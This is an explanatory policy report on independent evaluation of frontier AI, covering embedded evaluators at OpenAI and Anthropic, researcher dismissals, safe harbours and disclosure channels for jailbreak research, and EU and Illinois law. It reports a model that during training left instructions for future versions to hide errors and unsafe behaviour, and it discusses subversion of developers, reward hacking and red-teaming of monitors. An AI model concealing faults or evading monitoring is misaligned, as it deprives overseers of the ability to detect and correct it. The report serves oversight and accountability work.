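Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against the company. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people with employee-level access will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents and will leave some unreviewed.

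Krell is right about the volume, which had already overwhelmed the Hugging Face investigators (see section 6). He proposes adding evaluators as models become more capable, but this would be difficult for METR to do alone. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already at Anthropic. Similar teams at five developers would take 30 people, well over half of its staff. The comparison with banks has another weakness, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. Other critics quoted by Tom's Hardware think that private auditors will bring the conflicts of interest seen in accounting, and that only regulation by states would be adequate.

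### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he said. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation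 of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned the remaining staff that they too could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

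The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company did not make clear whether it had told the employees what the further breach was. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both versions therefore include contact with outsiders, but they differ on whether the employees broke the rules and whether OpenAI used those rules as a pretext.

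The firings could harm embedded evaluation even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Suppose an evaluator asks a Heron engineer whether the company monitors all its agents. The engineer knows that her team switched the monitor off for a weekend, but she isn't sure whether that is confidential, and she has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information. Her safest answer is to refer the evaluator to the official documentation. The dismissed employees said in their open letter that the firings were having this kind of chilling effect. A company can reduce this effect by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, and by giving reasons when it punishes someone for disclosing too much.

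Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the organisations it named in November, but METR's new task was smaller than the one METR had proposed.

### What OpenAI agreed with the four organisations

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro, the company said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's September promise. The accord specifies no level of access (see section 2), so OpenAI could comply with it fully and still fall well short of what Altman promised.

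The table draws on Transluce's account of its terms, the announcements Mowshowitz quotes, and press reports. A dash means these sources give no details.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
| Staff | Six | – | – | Researchers who study models' internal computations |
| Models and documents | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning and rewards from training, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
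| Pay | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, under METR's general policy | – |
| Approval of staff | – | OpenAI must approve each person | – | – |
| Talks with employees | Only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo may suggest others | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
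| Internal-only models | Access to some unreleased models | Access to at least one, but no published results | – | – |
| Disputes | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | To OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and a board committee | – | – |

The agreements have little in common except that each places evaluators inside a company. For readers of the eventual reports, the most important difference is whether an organisation is checking OpenAI's claims, doing research with the company or helping it improve its product.

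#### Apollo Research

Apollo's pilot is the closest to an audit. It will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers (see section 6), including whether training rewarded subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had already published these claims in its own research, so OpenAI did not write them. One report will cover training incentives, and another will cover evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

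The agreement also gives Apollo Research much of the evidence about training that it had argued outsiders should routinely inspect (see section 6). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example of what such evidence can reveal. OpenAI had found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

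Six people working for four months will have about 500 working days between them, whereas the three investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 days on site. Apollo's work will still fall short of a full audit, because its four claims are not a standard with a pass mark. One claim is that "strong" evaluations do not bring out subversion, and Apollo has to decide which evaluations count as strong. Its conclusions will also apply only to the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI.

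Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells software that monitors AI agents (see section 3) and will now judge whether OpenAI's monitoring works. An unfavourable finding could help Apollo sell its product, while a favourable one could please a possible customer. Apollo should disclose this interest in both reports, since readers can't tell which way it might bias the findings.

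Under the most unusual term, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For instance, if the Heron engineer told Apollo about the weekend without monitoring, Apollo could publish this only once it found the gap in the logs or the company confirmed it. If the company declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

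This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a formal confirmation puts the company on record. But the most valuable information employees can offer is often unwritten, and the rule lets OpenAI keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

#### Transluce

Transluce will mainly examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models available to it.

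The result will be closer to an expert's review than to an audit. Transluce is judging a company's practice and will publish its findings, as an auditor might, but nobody has set a standard for how much deception a good test should catch. The six weeks begin in early December and include Christmas and New Year, so Transluce will probably have only slightly more than the 20 business days that AEF-1 mentions.

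OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest. These grounds are reasonable, and screening for conflicts of interest could even protect the assessment. But the screening would be more reassuring if someone other than OpenAI decided who had a conflict, because OpenAI could treat outspoken criticism as one.

#### METR

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within this run and design its own searches and experiments.

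This is research more than an audit, since METR is looking for failures that OpenAI has missed rather than checking a particular claim. It is also fairly independent, because METR chooses the questions. Selecting the run by size was a good decision, because OpenAI might otherwise pick one that had gone smoothly. But a single run can't show whether the others were safe.

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to another red-teaming exercise on the company's monitoring system, like the one METR and Redwood conducted there in the summer. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two non-profits had not verified the fixes, which a second exercise could do.

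#### Goodfire

Goodfire's work is best described as consultancy. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and he welcomes it anyway because OpenAI needs more help understanding its models. That seems right, but it is a problem to group the arrangement with the other three as an independent assessment. If Goodfire helps correct a fault during training and later tells the public that the model is safe, it will be judging its own work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and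 that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but its owners now know what OpenAI might pay for the firm, and a possible sale is a stronger financial tie than most consulting fees.

### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

OpenAI's earlier terms required outside testers to get its written approval before they published anything (see section 5). The new agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better. Transluce says it has editorial control over its report, and Apollo will publish its own conclusions. Neither describes a right for OpenAI to block a report altogether, so it would be wrong to call the general arrangement a veto.

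The redaction rights are still broad. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". That covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since the reason for embedding evaluators is to give them access to non-public information. The contract describes this as a right to "request" redactions, but Transluce lists it among the restrictions on its report and says it could limit the evidence it can share. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

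Apollo's agreement usefully bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the word "simply" weakens this limit. Suppose Apollo discovers that a particular reward taught a model to conceal its mistakes. The finding is embarrassing, and the reward's design is also a trade secret. OpenAI could cite the trade secret to remove the evidence when its main concern was the embarrassment, and nobody outside could prove it. The promise would be much easier to enforce if an independent person read the passage and decided whether the secret was genuine.

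The one outright ban stops Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed 10 per cent of deceptive answers from a released model and 40 per cent from an internal one, the public would learn only about the 10 per cent. The ban would also have prevented Transluce from reporting on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack (see section 6). Protecting an unreleased product from competitors is a legitimate aim, but OpenAI could still do that if it let Transluce describe failures without naming the model or its abilities.

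The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. This is a safeguard, because people with authority over the company will see the evidence that managers removed from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee if it cannot resolve them with OpenAI's executives. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so no one outside the organisation can overrule a refusal. The dismissed employees had addressed their letter to the same committee a month earlier.

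### How far the agreements are from employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it had good reason to present its agreement favourably. This suggests that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. According to NPR, Korbak called the September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

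Critics object most to the limits on conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who knows only the approved employees will tend to learn only about the problems those people know about. After the October dismissals, the list of approved employees has the advantage that anyone on it clearly has permission to talk. But it also helps OpenAI work out who told Apollo something unwelcome. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

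Von Arx also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging software OpenAI's staff use. Messages can contain information that formal documents leave out. Heron's safety file might state that the company monitors every agent, while an employee writes in a message that someone turned the monitor off because it was slowing down a test. Companies have some good reasons to keep such messages private, including that people discuss personal matters in them. Evaluators could address most of these concerns by searching only the channels about training and safety, which is closer to what a new colleague on those teams would read.

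METR's assessment is also narrower than it wanted. Its October proposal described how to study the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents. Ideally, evaluators would have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote to its announcement, which Mother Jones found, OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this.

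OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It also gave the general reply that no standards exist yet and that it expects access to deepen (see section 1). Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

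The point about standards is only partly right. No official body has defined embedded evaluation, but evaluators had published conditions for it in September and October, and Anthropic had accepted many of them a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could have adopted the same terms for METR, which was already working under them at Anthropic. In OpenAI's favour, it has agreements with four organisations, while only one evaluator has employee-like access at Anthropic.

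OpenAI's promise to deepen access has more support, because its arrangements with evaluators clearly improved within a few months. After two researchers tested its monitoring system in the summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. Apollo and Transluce are now allowed to tell readers when redactions matter, and Apollo is sending six people.

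OpenAI and Transluce intend to conduct a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Until they do, OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request from Transluce. Transluce has promised to publish those requests and OpenAI's answers, so the public will at least be able to see which ones the company refused.

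## Testing without the company's permission

Evaluators need an invitation to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but an academic or journalist can open an ordinary account, test a released model and publish what she finds. The company doesn't pay her, choose her, set her questions or see her draft, so she meets the conditions for independence in section 5 more fully than most invited evaluators. However, the company can close her account and may be able to sue her.

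### What an uninvited tester risks

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibit abuse of the platform, and these clauses often cover breaching a model's guardrails, which is what a red team tries to do. The terms are also vague in places, differ between companies and change without a regular schedule. A researcher comparing chatbots from all five companies therefore has to guess whether each company's terms allow her study.

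The most likely penalty is losing the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check every case. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and gave no warning or reason. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's bans on the artist's credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

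Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear whether either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

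These risks affect what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, wait to see whether someone else gets punished for similar work, or share their results only with close contacts. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without risking an account, or OpenAI's models, which were powerful, widely used and easy to reach through an online interface. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to attack its models. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone who gave up on such work, so it can't show how many studies were never done.

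### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two such promises, covering any behaviour their usage policies forbid. The promises would protect a researcher who asks Heron for ransomware to test its filter, and one who finds a way into other customers' accounts.

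Under the legal promise, the company would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under the copyright law and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she acted in good faith.

Under the technical promise, which concerns accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, would not restrict research merely because it was against the company's interests, and would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users or reading their data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

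#### Who judges good faith

Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in their existing safe harbours. This gives a researcher little protection after she has found something embarrassing to the company, when she needs it most. Longpre and colleagues propose judging researchers afterwards by their conduct. A researcher could then rely on the legal promise in court if she could show she had followed the rules.

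They suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. Universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, giving them access that the company can trace and taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension, within a fixed time such as 30 days. Researchers could register their plans beforehand so that the company and the reviewer could compare any suspicious requests with the stated purpose.

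The University of Michigan set a precedent for the first method by acting as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But the paper acknowledges that companies could choose only friendly partners. The proposed checks also include whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Many journalists would fail that check, and so might the artist whom Midjourney suspended. A safe harbour for them would need to depend mainly on their conduct.

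No company can promise protection from criminal charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. However, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For instance, a test of whether Heron produces biased medical advice may not count as security research.

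### What companies offered in 2024 and what they offer now

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that none had a full safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected security research. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the limits remained unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the problem. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing against a penalty.

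More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) said the companies had made uneven progress on their 2023 promise to encourage outside reporting (see section 2).

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a ready-made safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if others do. HackerOne says that withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competitor, may not count as good faith. CyberScoop names no frontier developer that had adopted the safe harbour, and says OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to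 use.

Researchers who face no legal risk still need somewhere to send their findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe which companies accept reports of jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they write partly from their own frustrations.

| Company | Safe harbour in early 2024 | Channel for jailbreak reports in August 2026 |
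|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | A bounty programme for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as the judge of good faith | A similar bounty programme, plus one open to anybody for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model |
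| Google | None | Feedback forms inside its products |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta as the judge of good faith | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Not in the survey | An email address |

The email address may not be much use. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company may have a reason to ignore such reports, because a record that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

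The bounty programmes pay researchers but also restrict what they can disclose. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's rules forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. The companies also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic, for example, awards its model safety bounties at its own discretion, using an internal scale.

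Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks is much better, though it pays nothing. It requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic started the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave plausibly attribute the difference between the two programmes to this outside pressure, since weapons-related jailbreaks are at least as dangerous as hacking-related ones.

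*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy project Disclose.io, finds that ten US state bills on frontier AI contain no safe harbour, even for security researchers who use a model only as a tool.

### Reporting one flaw to many companies

In 2025 Longpre and 33 others published a second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts. Researchers would use a standard report that helps the company reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Companies would protect researchers who followed the rules, much as in the 2024 proposal. A Disclosure Coordination Center would track known flaws and what developers had done about them.

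The centre matters because AI flaws are often "transferable", meaning an attack on one model also works on others with similar training data or designs. Anyone who finds such a flaw currently has to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

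Their tool, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher write a single report and choose who should receive it. It asks for six pieces of information and offers up to 30 more fields where relevant. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool refers the user to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. FLARE-AI could save researchers a lot of work, but at its release in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

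Companies also need to agree on how serious a flaw is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The gain in ability counts most, because a jailbreak that offers no more than existing tools adds little danger. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The Forum's members are developers, but a published scale would at least let outsiders challenge a low grade.

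### Where software security is a poor guide

These proposals borrow heavily from software security. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of software flaws, contacted the affected companies and arranged when to publish. Researchers traditionally kept a flaw confidential for a few months while the company fixed it. Many companies pay for reports. When a researcher and a company disagree about whether research was done in good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common best practice.

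AI testers have less established practice to follow than software testers when they report flaws. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for weaknesses, said that software testing has rules about whom to tell and when. For AI flaws, his procedure was simply to write a paper and post it online.

An AI model's answers also vary from run to run. Repeating the same steps usually reproduces a software flaw, but a prompt that defeats Heron's filter once may fail the next time. A useful report therefore has to state how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded.

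It may also be unclear who should fix the flaw. Suppose a bank builds Heron into its customer service, and the chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another. The fault could be in the model, in the bank's instructions or in the software that connects them. Carlini noted that a flaw in a model supplied through an online interface affects every business that uses it, so telling the developer may not be enough.

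A flaw may have no simple fix, even when it is obvious which company is responsible. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about how hard jailbreaks are to fix, the company and its customers would still benefit from knowing about the flaw.

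Some experts think people exaggerate these differences. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told the same workshop that finding AI flaws is very similar to finding software flaws. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

Both views are partly right, because "flaw" covers very different problems. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request, from most problems with a model's behaviour. Transluce gives developers advance notice of the vulnerabilities. The distinction is sensible, because criminals gain nothing from learning that Heron flatters its users, while the users would benefit from knowing at once.

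### One prompt and three companies

Suppose a university group finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of Heron and two rival chatbots, Plover and Dunlin. The group tries the prompt with 200 harmful requests on each chatbot, and it works 120 times on Heron, 70 times on Plover and 30 times on Dunlin.

Without a safe harbour, Heron's maker notices the requests and closes the university's account. This also ends another student's study of how well Heron translates medical leaflets. Plover's maker has a bounty programme, but the group would have to sign an agreement that might prevent it from warning the other two companies. Dunlin's maker sends an automated reply. The university's lawyers don't know whether the hacking law applies and advise the group to say nothing.

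The group now has only bad options. If it signs the agreement, Plover's maker may fix its chatbot while the other two stay vulnerable. If it publishes the prompt, criminals can use it the same day. If it keeps quiet, all three remain vulnerable until somebody else finds the prompt.

Now suppose all three companies have adopted both promises and accept shared reports. The group registers its plan before testing. When Heron's maker notices the harmful requests, it checks the plan and leaves the account open. The group sends one report to all three companies on the same day, listing its success rate against each model, and agrees to wait 90 days before publishing.

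Heron's maker fixes the problem in three weeks and Plover's in ten. An engineer at Dunlin's maker tries the prompt five times, finds that it never works and closes the report. A prompt that works 15 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row about 44 per cent of the time. The group asks her to try 20 requests, which would all fail only about 4 per cent of the time, and she finds the flaw. Dunlin's maker still hasn't fixed it after 90 days. The group publishes the prompt's success rates and the companies' responses but keeps the prompt secret.

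The safe harbour let the group finish its work and warn the public, but it didn't force Dunlin's maker to repair anything. If Dunlin's maker had refused to join, the other two companies' promises would not have protected the group from it. HackerOne says that a company adopting HackerOne's safe harbour can authorise research only on its own systems.

### Could a safe harbour do more harm than good?

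A criminal could claim to be a researcher. This would help him little in court, because the legal promise covers only people who followed the rules, and someone who used Heron's ransomware against a hospital broke them. The technical promise is riskier, since a company that leaves an account open during an investigation may be helping an attacker. Registration reduces this risk. The company could also still suspend an account at once if it saw signs of real harm, provided the researcher could appeal. Longpre and colleagues admit that the possible effects on misuse need more empirical study.

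Another objection is that uninvited testers arrive too late, because they can test only released models (see section 3). They also usually have only black-box access (see section 6). However, they have found serious problems in released models, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages and ways for customers to remove a model's safety training through the company's own service. They also bring skills that a company might not think to hire. They are therefore a useful addition to invited evaluators, but not a replacement.

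Publication is a more serious concern, because a working jailbreak can help people do harm. A 90-day delay protects the public if the company fixes the flaw in that time. The delay doesn't work for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. Researchers should therefore sometimes withhold a prompt permanently, even after other companies have fixed their models.

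Researchers can still safely publish a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Withholding findings has risks too, because criminals look for jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them plan attacks and design explosives.

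## What would oblige companies to be tested and to act on the results

The safe harbour in section 8 let researchers publish a flaw in the Dunlin chatbot, but could not force the chatbot's maker to fix it. The voluntary commitments in section 2 cannot compel companies either, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to introduce legal requirements.

A company can owe the public three duties. Suppose an evaluator could show that Heron, the imaginary chatbot, writes usable ransomware in 14 per cent of cases. A duty to be tested would require Heron's maker to let her run the test. A duty to disclose would require that her figure reach the public or a regulator. A duty to act would require the company to repair, restrict or withdraw Heron. A law can impose any of these without the others, so a company that must accept a test and publish the result may still be free to keep selling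 the same model.

### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union comes closest to imposing all three duties. Since 2 August 2025 its AI Act has required developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold all the leading models exceed. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

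The Act leaves open who does the testing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is more specific. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models as well as their own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
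- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable. Testing a slightly altered model from scratch would waste scarce experts' time, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But the company is the first to judge whether each exception applies. Heron's maker could describe Heron 2 as a safer version of Heron, or set terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody. How strict the exceptions are therefore depends on the European Commission's AI Office, which receives the company's safety report and can challenge its reasoning.

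Companies can also decline to sign the code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

The European Commission's powers make the biggest difference. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. It can do this when the company's documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

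Signatories to the code send their full safety report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. The code gives outside evaluators no general right to publish their own accounts of tests they were invited to run.

### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which starts in January 2027, do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two.

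SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits as an incentive. Certification would have been voluntary, so a confident or reckless company could have declined it. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report auditors' misconduct. The register would help regulate audits but would not require any developer to be audited.

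The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

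The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on transparency and risk management. The most important rule requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

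This requires the company to be audited, not to have its models tested. The framework must cover how the company uses third parties to assess risks, and a report on each new model must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. But the Act sets no minimum for their involvement, so a company that involved them very little might still comply by saying so, as under the Seoul commitments.

#### How far the company must act

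The auditor's report must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but the Act does not require the company to follow them. It does penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which creates a limited duty to act. Suppose Heron's maker has promised in its framework not to release a version whose filter lets through more than 5 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. If an auditor finds that the company's own tests gave 8 per cent and that it released the model anyway, the attorney general could sue. If the framework had set the limit at 10 per cent, the same release would have been lawful.

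The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This is better than the silent revisions described in section 2, because readers can judge the reasons. But the requirement doesn't stop a company from loosening a limit it is about to exceed.

The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company that barely qualifies, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more (see section 6), so a company could in theory save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though the bad publicity would probably cost it more than it saved.

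#### What the public and the state can see

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act does not assign anyone to check whether a redaction was justified. The state may request the report, but its copy is subject to the same redactions.

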